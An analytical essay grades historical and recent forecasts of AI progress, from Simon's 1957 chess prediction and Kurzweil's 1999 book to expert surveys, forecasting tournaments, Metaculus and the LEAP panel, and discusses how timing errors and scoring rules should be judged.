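*Dow 36,000* was easy to grade because it named a number and a rough date. Few forecasts that look ten or more years ahead include both. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review by Luke Muehlhauser, tried to measure how accurate such forecasts have been, but mostly found reasons why it is hard to tell. Muehlhauser looked for existing evaluations and then commissioned a new one that aimed to check at least 400 old forecasts, but its results were also difficult to learn from.

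Vagueness is the most obvious obstacle to scoring. A 1964 forecast said that by 2000 automation would advance from "many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether "high-IQ machines" would include a machine that does well on IQ tests and nothing else, or one that only beats people at chess. Precise forecasts can also be impossible to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two available sources disagreed substantially, and one counted from age 15.

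Old forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Being right half the time is a good record for someone who claimed 50% confidence but a poor one for someone who claimed 90%. Forecasters also had little reason to be careful, because as far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent exercises ever went back to check the predictions. People are therefore left arguing from anecdotes, listing a few old predictions that look prescient if they trust long-range forecasting, or a few that failed badly if they don't.

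### How soon forecasts stop being informative

Economists have better data, and their results are discouraging. Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, call a forecast informative if it beats someone who always predicts the long-run average. The usual measure is

R²(h) = 1 − (mean squared error of forecasts made h periods ahead) / (variance of the outcome)

which is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for useless ones. It can fall quickly even for a perfect forecaster. Suppose half of any departure from average growth carries over to the next quarter, and everything else is unpredictable. The best possible forecast then has an R² of 25% one quarter ahead, 6% two quarters ahead and 0.4% a year ahead.

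Breitung and Knüppel tested the average forecasts of professional economists for the G7 countries and the euro area. On average, forecasts of economic growth were informative only two quarters ahead, and forecasts of the main economic variables were barely informative beyond two to four quarters. In other studies they cite, the limit ranges from one to six quarters, partly because the studies measure growth differently.

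These limits apply to growth rates, which fluctuate around an average. For a series with a lasting trend, R² approaches 1 in a long sample even if the forecaster knows only the trend, so Breitung and Knüppel apply their tests to changes in the series instead. Likewise, a forecaster of AI progress shows skill only by predicting more accurately than an extrapolation of the trend.

Forecasting skill declines at different rates in different subjects. Muehlhauser found that expert accuracy in Tetlock's 2005 book declined less than he had assumed, though people often cite the book for the claim that accuracy falls to chance within five years. Tetlock's specialists in nuclear proliferation, a subject that changes slowly, still had an advantage after 25 years.

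### Chess in ten years

In November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a talk, written with Allen Newell, that contained four predictions about computers. The two had helped build one of the first programs to prove theorems in logic. Their first prediction was that a computer would hold the world chess title by 1967, provided that it was allowed to compete (quoted in Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020).

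IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. This took 39.5 years instead of ten, so the timing error was about 30 years, or a factor of four. In an email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons.

The chess victory that Simon and Newell predicted did come, but it did little to support the theory behind their prediction. They expected computers to succeed through heuristics, rules of thumb like the ones people use, and they thought that programming these would also explain human intuition. Deep Blue relied mainly on brute force, examining about 200 million positions a second.

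Their second prediction was that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" by 1967. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. If that result is too obscure to count as important, the prediction came true in 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The timing error is 29 or 59 years, depending on which result counts. The third prediction was that critics would find considerable aesthetic value in music written by computers, and whether it has come true depends on which critics one consults. The fourth was that most psychological theories would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them. Most still don't, and nothing suggests that this will change soon.

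### A sceptic who was right for a while

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus answered these claims in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. He reported that a chess program by Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. He also cited an already failed forecast by Herbert Gelernter, who had written a program for proving theorems in geometry. Gelernter said in 1960 that hardly any expert doubted machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years.

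Dreyfus saw a pattern of early success, then grand claims, then unexpected difficulty. He explained it by sorting intelligent activities into four areas. He argued that computers could handle rote association and simple formal problems such as checkers, but would make only limited progress on complex formal problems such as chess and Go. In his view, they could not handle activities that depend on context, such as translating ordinary language and recognising distorted patterns. His table lists "None" under "kinds of program" for this last area. He concluded that "the boundary is near" and that machines able to cope with everyday ambiguity could not be digital computers.

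When Simon's ten years ended in 1967, Dreyfus's forecast had been more accurate than Simon's. But digital computers later mastered chess and Go, translated ordinary language and recognised objects in photographs. Dreyfus was wrong about direction, because he expected progress to stop and it continued. He gave no date, so his timing error can't be measured.

Dreyfus thought that programmers could never write down all the rules for using context, because people learn such things from examples. The programs that eventually succeeded at translation also learned from examples. He quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's wish for a computer that worked with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities", which fairly describes a neural network. But he wrongly assumed that this needed a different kind of machine. Digital computers could do it once they were much faster and ran a different kind of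 program.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, call parts of Dreyfus's paper "astoundingly prescient" but say that he pushed his predictions to extremes. They think it would have been reasonable to doubt him in 1965, because he had no expertise in computing and most confident outsiders are wrong. His case is therefore a poor argument for trusting outsiders in general.

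### Moravec's hardware and Kurzweil's

The roboticist Hans Moravec thought Simon and Newell had made a more basic mistake than choosing the wrong date. In Hanson and Moravec (1998), an online exchange, he said they had tried to reach full intelligence by copying only the conscious part of thought. He said most thinking was unconscious, and that reproducing it would take trillions of operations a second and a vast store of knowledge.

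In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) based his forecast of machine intelligence on a forecast of computer hardware. He predicted that machines would match people within 40 years, by 2028. He estimated that the brain performs 10 trillion operations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030.

The hardware arrived earlier than Moravec forecast. He notes in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that Virginia Tech had already built a machine of that speed for about $6 million. In 2020 Sony and Microsoft began selling $500 game consoles that did about 10 trillion arithmetic operations a second. If those operations are comparable with the ones Moravec counted, the date he forecast for cheap machines was about ten years too late.

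Moravec's earlier forecasts look much worse, mainly because they assumed a far larger budget. In 1974 he thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could produce enough computing power for human-level AI in about ten years. By the late 1990s he had stopped expecting anyone to pay for a crash programme, and his date had moved to about 2030, for a $1,000 machine. His 1974 chart had the cost of transistors falling a hundredfold every decade. At that rate, going from a budget of about $3 billion to one of $1,000 takes 32 years. He had also raised his estimate of the brain's power from 1 trillion to 100 trillion operations a second, which takes another ten. Adding 42 years to 1984 gives 2026, close to his later date, so his view of hardware progress had hardly changed.

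Moravec's forecast of human-level AI is still unresolved, and he later changed it. In his essay *Rise of the Robots*, he gave the date as 2040. He also predicted that by 2010 there would be robots as big as people, with roughly the mind of a lizard, that could vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. In 2010 the robots in people's homes were mostly small vacuum cleaners. Moravec was right that computing power mattered, but he expected machines to repeat the order in which brains evolved, with movement and perception first and abstract thought last. AI instead learned to write essays and prove theorems before it could reliably tidy a room.

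The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a much bolder hardware forecast in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He expected a computer costing about $6,000 in today's money to do 20,000 trillion operations a second in 2019. The blog post *kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (Future and Cosmos, 2019) compares this with an Apple desktop that did 11 trillion, about 1,800 times fewer. Spending the money on graphics cards would have cut the gap to roughly 400 times, and counting lower-precision operations would cut it further.

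A factor of 1,000, used here as a round figure, is about ten doublings. The forecast was therefore ten years too early if computing per dollar doubles every year, as Kurzweil roughly assumed, and 25 years too early if it doubles every two and a half years, which is closer to the recent record of graphics chips.

### How graders scored Kurzweil

Kurzweil's book contains enough predictions with dates for other people to grade them in bulk. Armstrong and colleagues split its predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them in random order. The volunteers rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and could not classify the rest. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that a separate group of volunteers rated 30% true and 57% false.

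Kurzweil counted 102 of his 108 predictions as correct in one review, and 127 of 147, or 86%, in a later one. According to Luu's *futurist predictions*, 12 of those 127 were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Tolerance on dates explains little of the gap between his 86% and the independent graders' 42%, because the graders also accepted anything that had come true by 2011. The two reviews covered different sets of predictions, but most of the gap probably comes from Kurzweil's generous reading of his own predictions. He is also badly placed to ask for more tolerance on dates, because he began studying technological trends after seeing how many technology businesses fail through bad timing, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*.

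Armstrong and colleagues consider 42% impressive because many of the statements were quite specific. That is a judgement call, since nobody recorded how other people in 1999 would have answered. The 172 statements are also far from independent, since many depend on the same trend in computing.

Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse than those for 2009. In a later exercise, 34 volunteers assessed 105 statements and rated about half of them plainly false. They unanimously judged that five had failed, all about virtual reality and lifelike remote contact. Some people argue that his picture of 2009 was a good description of 2019. If so, he may have been ten years early throughout, in which case the 2019 predictions would come true around 2029, or he may have expected everything to happen twice as fast as it does, which would put them around 2039. The delay may also vary between predictions.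 Remote teaching and meetings, which he had predicted would be the norm in 2019, became so in 2020 because of a pandemic.

Kurzweil's best-known forecast, that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, is unresolved. Language models have passed for human in five-minute text chats, but his bet on the forecast with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor requires hours of questioning.

### Hinton's advice about radiologists

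In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said at a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, but allowed that it might take ten, a period that ended last month.

His forecast about skill was partly right. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes systems that find abnormalities, measure tumours and move urgent scans up the queue, and some that draft a preliminary interpretation. But Wu argues that radiologists must understand a task well enough to notice when the machine is wrong, so AI has not surpassed them at the whole job.

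Hinton's advice implied a forecast about jobs that got the direction wrong. *Geoffrey Hinton Could Perhaps Be Right About AI… but Wrong About Radiologists* (Dans, 2026) reports that demand for radiologists has risen by 26% and that nearly all of them use AI daily. They earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez). Some of the evidence cited against Hinton is irrelevant, however. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) cites a shortage of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco area, but technologists operate the scanners, and Hinton was talking about the doctors who read the images.

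In 2025 Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about timing but not direction. That is fair for image analysis, but it doesn't justify his advice to stop training radiologists, which assumed that a machine good at reading scans would leave them with too little to do. An American radiologist trains for about five years after medical school, so a hospital that took the advice in 2016 would have been short of new radiologists from 2021.

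### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published a draft report that turned Moravec's approach into a probability distribution for the arrival of "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. She estimated how much computation training such a system would take, using several biological comparisons, or "anchors". The lowest was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations, and the highest was all the computation done by nervous systems over evolution, about 10⁴¹. She weighted these anchors and projected when somebody could afford each amount as hardware became cheaper, algorithms improved and budgets grew. This gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median date of about 2050.

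Two years later Cotra raised her probability for 2036 to 35% and moved her median to about 2040. In a 2023 discussion her median was about 2036 for AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs. These changes partly reflect differences in what she was forecasting. In 2022 she pictured a somewhat lower bar than before, and the 2023 question was different again. She also cited evidence such as the continued success of larger models and cases of surprisingly fast progress.

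No such AI exists yet, so the forecast is unresolved, but one of its inputs can be checked. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that for language models it had halved about every eight months. Over six years, halving every two and a half years cuts the requirement by a factor of 5, while halving every eight months cuts it by a factor of 512. If the faster rate held from 2020 to 2026, Cotra underestimated the gain from better algorithms by a factor of about 100. The model's premise that more computation and better algorithms would drive progress has proved more accurate than its halving time.

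### What language models would never do

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made an unusually testable claim on a podcast in January 2022. He said that no text explains that an object resting on a table moves when you push the table, so a model trained only on text would never learn this, not even a "GPT-5000". Within about a year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly. Their answers may not show a general grasp of physics, but they contradict LeCun's argument that a lack of relevant text would keep models from learning his example.

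In January 2025 he predicted that within five years nobody sensible would use current language models as the central part of an AI system. They are still central in December 2026, but the deadline is not until 2030.

The psychologist Gary Marcus published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022. It gave no date, but if it meant that progress was about to slow, it had the direction wrong, because the length of tasks that AI models could complete, as measured by METR, kept doubling every seven months or faster. Marcus was more careful that December, when he predicted that the coming GPT-4 would still invent facts fluently and reason unreliably. GPT-4 did both when OpenAI released it three months later, but extending the existing trend would have led to the same prediction.

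In May 2022 Marcus also offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AI would not pass three of five tests by the end of 2029. The tests are explaining a film, answering questions about a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and converting mathematical proofs into a form computers can check. AI systems can already do much of the last two, but Marcus could still win because the tests demand reliability. Cooking looks like the test AI is least likely to pass.

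### The scores together

The table counts a forecast's direction as right if the quantity moved the way the forecaster said, or if the predicted event happened. Timing error can be measured in years only for the chess and hardware forecasts.

| Forecast | Direction | Size or timing error | Stated mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: chess champion by 1967 | Right | 30 years too early | Wrong: brute-force search won |
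| Dreyfus, 1965: digital computers near their limit | Wrong | No date given | Right about written rules, wrong about digital machines |
| Moravec, 1988: 10 trillion operations a second for $1,000 by 2030 | Right | About 10 years too late | Right |
| Moravec, 1988: human-level machines by 2028 | Unresolved | Unresolved | Right about computing power, wrong about the order of abilities |
| Kurzweil, 1999: 20 million billion operations a second for $6,000 in 2019 | Right | About 1,000 times too high, or 10 to 25 years too early | Right trend, wrong rate |
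| Kurzweil, 1999: Turing test passed by 2029 | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| Hinton, 2016: AI better than radiologists by 2021 or 2026 | Right for parts of image reading | Too early for the whole job | Learning from images worked |
| Hinton, 2016: no need to train radiologists | Wrong | Demand rose 26% | Wrong: skill at reading scans did not replace the job |
| Cotra, 2020: transformative AI, median 2050 | Unresolved | Median moved 10 years earlier by 2022 | Right so far, but algorithms improved faster |
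| LeCun, 2022: text-only models never learn that objects move with a table | Wrong | "Never" lasted about a year | Wrong |
| LeCun, 2025: language models no longer central by 2030 | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| Marcus, 2022: deep learning hitting a wall | Wrong | No date given | Disputed |
| Marcus, 2022: AI fails at least three of five tests through 2029 | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved |

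The last column matters most when deciding whether to trust a forecaster again. Moravec's date for cheap hardware was off by a decade, but he had correctly identified a driver of progress, so his next hardware forecast deserved attention. Simon and Newell's chess forecast came true through a method they had not expected, which gives much less reason to trust the next forecast based on their theory.

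### Did the errors change sign?

Both before and after 2000, enthusiasts mostly erred by being too early and sceptics by being too late or too pessimistic. Before 2000, Simon, Newell and Kurzweil were too early, while Dreyfus's predictions and Moravec's hardware forecast were too late or too pessimistic. Since then, Hinton has been too early and LeCun too late. These forecasts therefore don't show the clean change that people often describe, from expecting everything too soon to expecting it too late.

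A forecast's subject seems to be a better guide than its decade to whether the predicted date was too early or too late. Forecasts about robots, virtual reality and jobs tended to be too early, while recent forecasts about language, mathematics and software have tended to be too late. Timing errors also differed by subject within Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, which was too late on Diplomacy and too early on propaganda.

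Some of the apparent change also comes from when people check the forecasts. While a forecast date is still in the future, we can find out that it was too late, because the event may happen first, but we can't yet find out that it was too early. This applies to Cotra's 2050 median, Legg's date of 2028 and Aschenbrenner's of 2027. Simon's deadline passed long ago, so his error is visible. A reviewer in 2026 will therefore find mostly late errors among long forecasts made since 2020, even if those forecasts are unbiased.

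### Why these examples are famous

Everyone in the table is well known, and several are known partly for the forecast listed there. "Stop training radiologists" is easy to remember. A colleague who said in 2016 that AI would gradually change radiologists' work would have been closer to the truth, but people would not still be writing articles about that prediction on its anniversaries.

The 95 dated forecasts of human-level AI that Armstrong and colleagues analysed show how much this could matter. Excluding dates after 2100, the forecasts had a standard deviation of about 26 years, with almost no difference between experts and non-experts. If the errors followed a bell curve and the average forecast were exactly right, the most premature of the 95 would still be expected to miss by about 65 years. An unbiased field could therefore look absurdly wrong or remarkably accurate, depending on which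 single forecast someone quoted.

A reviewer can avoid picking forecasters who suit the argument by using a list that somebody else made. *dan luu on futurist predictions* uses Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and examines those whose predictions were old enough to judge. But people may get onto such a list by making striking claims, so the sample can still be biased.

It also leaves open what counts as a good score. Luu and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, disagree about how well Kurzweil did, although they discuss much the same evidence. On his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky also reviewed predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and acknowledged that there is no clear numerical standard for "fine" or "bad". Settling the matter would require comparing the predictions with ordinary contemporaries' answers to the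 same questions, which hardly anyone collected before 2016.

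## Group forecasts: surveys, panels and tournaments since 2016

Researchers began to collect such answers on a large scale in 2016. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey also covered 32 narrower milestones, each put to between 24 and 52 people. The researchers fixed the questions in advance and kept all the answers, so nobody can choose afterwards which forecasts to remember.

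Each respondent gave three pairs of a date and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The group's median is the date at which the average curve reaches 50%, which for HLMI was 2061, 45 years after the 2016 survey.

### Laundry too early, mathematics too late

The medians for 20 of the 32 milestones were ten years away or less. Those dates have now passed, so a reviewer can see whether those forecasts were too early or too late. For milestones with later medians, a reviewer in 2026 can detect an error only if the forecast was too late.

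| Milestone | Median date in 2016 | What happened | Timing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | Early 2020 | The program Pluribus beat top professionals in July 2019 | About half a year too late |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | Early 2022 | Not reached by then | Too early |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | Late 2024 | Not reached by then | Too early |
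| Write a high-school history essay that earns high marks | Early 2026 | Chatbots could do this by early 2023 | About 3 years too late |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2050 | Reached by late 2025 | About 24 years too late |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | Late 2059 | Arguably reached in October 2026 | About 33 years too late |

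The Putnam date is based on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, that scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 papers, compared with 90 for the best human entrant. The last row is less certain. OpenAI released 706 significant mathematical results at once in October 2026, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), but the milestone also requires AI to choose the theorems it proves.

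Like the famous individual predictions, these forecasts were too early for physical work and too late for writing and mathematics. The pattern is more convincing here because the respondents were not picked for having said something memorable. Still, only 45 people gave a date for the Putnam and 30 for laundry.

### How wording moved the dates

Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the probability of HLMI within 10, 25 and 50 years, and the other half for the years by which its probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Both questions measure the same probability curve, but people who named years gave waits about 30% shorter, after adjusting for things like region and seniority.

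The effect was larger when the group repeated the survey in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a median of 17 years away for respondents who named years and 34 for those who gave probabilities. Nobody knows which wording gives more accurate forecasts, so the published median weights both sets of answers equally.

Asking about jobs instead of tasks made an even bigger difference. In 2016, respondents who were asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people gave a median of 122 years, compared with 45 for every task. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. Yet the gap was still about 70 years in 2023, and Grace and colleagues could not explain it. Perhaps people answer differently after thinking about particular jobs. Before giving a date for full automation,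 respondents considered four occupations, including AI researcher, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. In 2023 they most often named jobs in the "computer and mathematical" category.

A judge should therefore be wary of reading much into small timing errors in surveys. The forecast wait for a good school essay was about 1.5 times the actual wait, which is less than the difference wording alone made to HLMI forecasts in 2023. For the Putnam the ratio was about 3.6, which is harder to explain by wording.

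Forecasts also differed by where respondents had studied as undergraduates. In 2016 the median forecast for HLMI was 30 years away among those who had studied in Asia and 74 years away among those who had studied in North America. Seniority and citation count did not predict people's answers.

### Thirteen years earlier in one year

The forecast date for HLMI barely moved between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060. It jumped to 2047 in the autumn of 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents from six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found the wider sample made little difference.

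The milestone dates moved much less. Of the 32 milestones that respondents had also considered in 2022, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average date came forward by one year. Since a year had also passed, the average wait shrank by two years. Forecasts for HLMI and the milestones had moved in different directions once before. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that included some of the 2016 respondents. Their median date for HLMI had slipped from 2062 to 2076, although the 2019 respondents expected many milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016. A general forecast like the one for HLMI seems to depend on more than expectations for particular tasks, and it is a poor guide to them.

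The 2023 respondents still expected AI to progress far more slowly in mathematics than it did. They thought AI would take 22 years to prove theorems fit for top journals and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. OpenAI solved one of these, the Navier-Stokes problem, in September 2026, so the 27-year forecast was about nine times the actual wait.

The group ran another survey in 2024. Grace wrote in July 2025 that its results "should be out soon", replying to a question in AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*.

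### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI, climate and pandemics made forecasts from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT was released. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the organisers scored them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

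Both groups gave low probabilities to what AI went on to achieve, as Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
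| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four outcomes depended on how quickly language models improved, so they are closer to one surprise than four. If they were independent, the log score would favour the experts by 65 to 1, the product of the four probability ratios. The typical ratio on a single question was 2.8 to 1, which is modest evidence for the experts.

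Forecasters in the same tournament underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in two climate technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and experts 60 times as much. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate.

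The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, which scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

However, individual participants failed to beat two simple baselines, "no change" and "the trend continues". Many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits both baselines. Taking the median of all forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat "no change", but no evidence that it beat "the trend continues". Accuracy was unrelated to people's views on long-term risk.

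The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put this at 1% and experts at 9%.

### Good benchmark forecasts and a revenue surprise

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked 421 people for forecasts about 2025, and found most of them through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI describes the respondents as fairly junior and unusually worried about AI. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, 17 years before the median that Grace and colleagues had found a year earlier using almost the same definition.

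| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (an expert's solution scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
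| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark medians were good, with two almost exactly right, two too low and one too high. But the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced its o3 model while it was open (Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). That announcement alone raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so people who answered in January had much less left to predict.

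Revenue was almost twice the median forecast. The survey form gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, based partly on figures from August 2024, but the true figure at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. If respondents took $4.7 billion as current, the median implied growth by a factor of 3.4, while the actual factor was 4.75. On a logarithmic scale, the outdated starting point then accounts for about half of the error and underestimated growth for the other half. Revenue was doubling about every 5.3 months, so if growth was steady, it passed the median forecast of $16 billion in early August, five months earlier than predicted.

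Public concern rose, as the respondents forecast, but only from about 0.4% to 0.625%. They had expected an increase seven to nine times as large.

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the danger from its models, giving probabilities of 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with weapons such as biological ones. All three ratings went up. The forecasts' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, mainly because of the weapons question. Epoch AI notes that many respondents doubted AI could design truly new threats, but the weapons rating could also rise if AI gave beginners meaningful help, which it did.

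People who expected HLMI after 2030 were slightly more accurate on the survey as a whole than people who expected it by 2030, but the difference was not statistically significant. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think that the scores are weak evidence of how close HLMI is.

### One forecaster grades herself

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report, came third of the 421. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she graded the forecasts she had registered on 13 December 2024, a week before o3 was announced. Her forecasts were somewhat too high for nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and too high for public concern. She forecast revenue of about $17 billion, little more than half the actual figure.

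Cotra had misread the question as asking for total revenue during 2025, which was very close to $17 billion. She didn't accept this as an excuse, because she concluded that she must have produced her number by multiplying the annualised figure on the form, so the fair comparison was with annualised revenue. Forecasters rarely grade themselves this strictly, and Kurzweil certainly didn't.

She then published forecasts for the end of 2026, most of which can be graded in a few weeks. Her median for the three companies' annualised revenue was $110 billion, with an 80% chance that it would be below $300 billion. Since OpenAI and Anthropic had together reached about $100 billion by July, she has probably underestimated revenue again. Her median for METR's 50% time horizon was 24 hours, which will be hard to grade now that METR has changed its tasks.

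Cotra also listed five things that AI probably would not be able to do by the end of 2026, and expected about four of those predictions to be right. One was that AI would not write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. After the autumn's results, that prediction looks wrong, and it may not be the only one.

### Metaculus's record on AI

The longest public record of crowd forecasts about AI is on Metaculus, whose staff analysed it in 2023. Their analysis covered 64 yes/no questions and 88 that asked for a number or a date, on AI laws, funding and hardware as well as capabilities.

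| Average score (lower is better) | Yes/no questions (Brier) | Numbers and dates (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the crowd | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus's weighted forecast | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The weighted forecast gives more weight to people with good track records and pushes the result away from 50%. This improved scores on yes/no questions and slightly worsened them on the others. The CRPS here is calculated with each question's permitted range scaled to length 1, so it is not in years.

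A critic called the crowd's yes/no forecasts "near chance", citing a Brier score of 0.237 on a subset of the questions. Metaculus replied that questions can be hard even for a perfect forecaster. If an event's true probability is p, a forecaster who says p can expect a score of p(1 − p), which is worse than 0.207 whenever p is between about 30% and 70%. In a simulation that assumed the crowd's probabilities were exactly right, the crowd still scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

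The crowd therefore did better than guessing, but the baselines are weak. Always forecasting 50% ignores that most yes/no questions about dramatic events resolve "no". If 30% of the 64 questions resolved "yes", a forecaster who knew only that rate and gave 30% on every question would score 0.21, about the same as the crowd. The baseline for numbers and dates, which spreads probability evenly over the permitted range, is also easy to beat. The averages don't show whether the crowd tended to be too early or too late.

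Metaculus also tests AI systems as forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. This comparison doesn't measure how well people forecast AI, but bots this good could cheaply supply a competent rival forecast for every new question, which most old records lack.

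### The LEAP panel

LEAP, the panel that twice rated AI's likely impact by 2040, has asked the same people new questions about once a month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions, so a judge can compare each group's forecasts with those the other groups made at the same time.

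For quantities, panellists usually give three values, which they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. If q is the value stated for probability τ and y is the outcome, the penalty is

τ × (y − q) if the outcome is higher than q

(1 − τ) × (q − y) if it is lower

Suppose a benchmark score turns out to be 30%. A forecaster whose 25th percentile was 10% gets a penalty of 0.25 × 20 = 5 points. If their 25th percentile had been 50%, the penalty would have been 0.75 × 20 = 15 points, because the outcome should fall below the 25th percentile only a quarter of the time. This rule is proper, and at the median the penalty is half the absolute error.

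In one question, LEAP asks what share of its panel will say in 2030 that AI progress has been "rapid", a scenario in which AI can surpass the best human minds and workers. The average answer was 23%. Murphy and colleagues first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, which is a different claim. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

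Few of the panel's questions have resolved, but AI results passed or nearly passed two short-range forecasts within weeks. In a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, panellists forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

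A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in 20. The forecast was almost certainly too low, but the five-year error is less precise than it looks.

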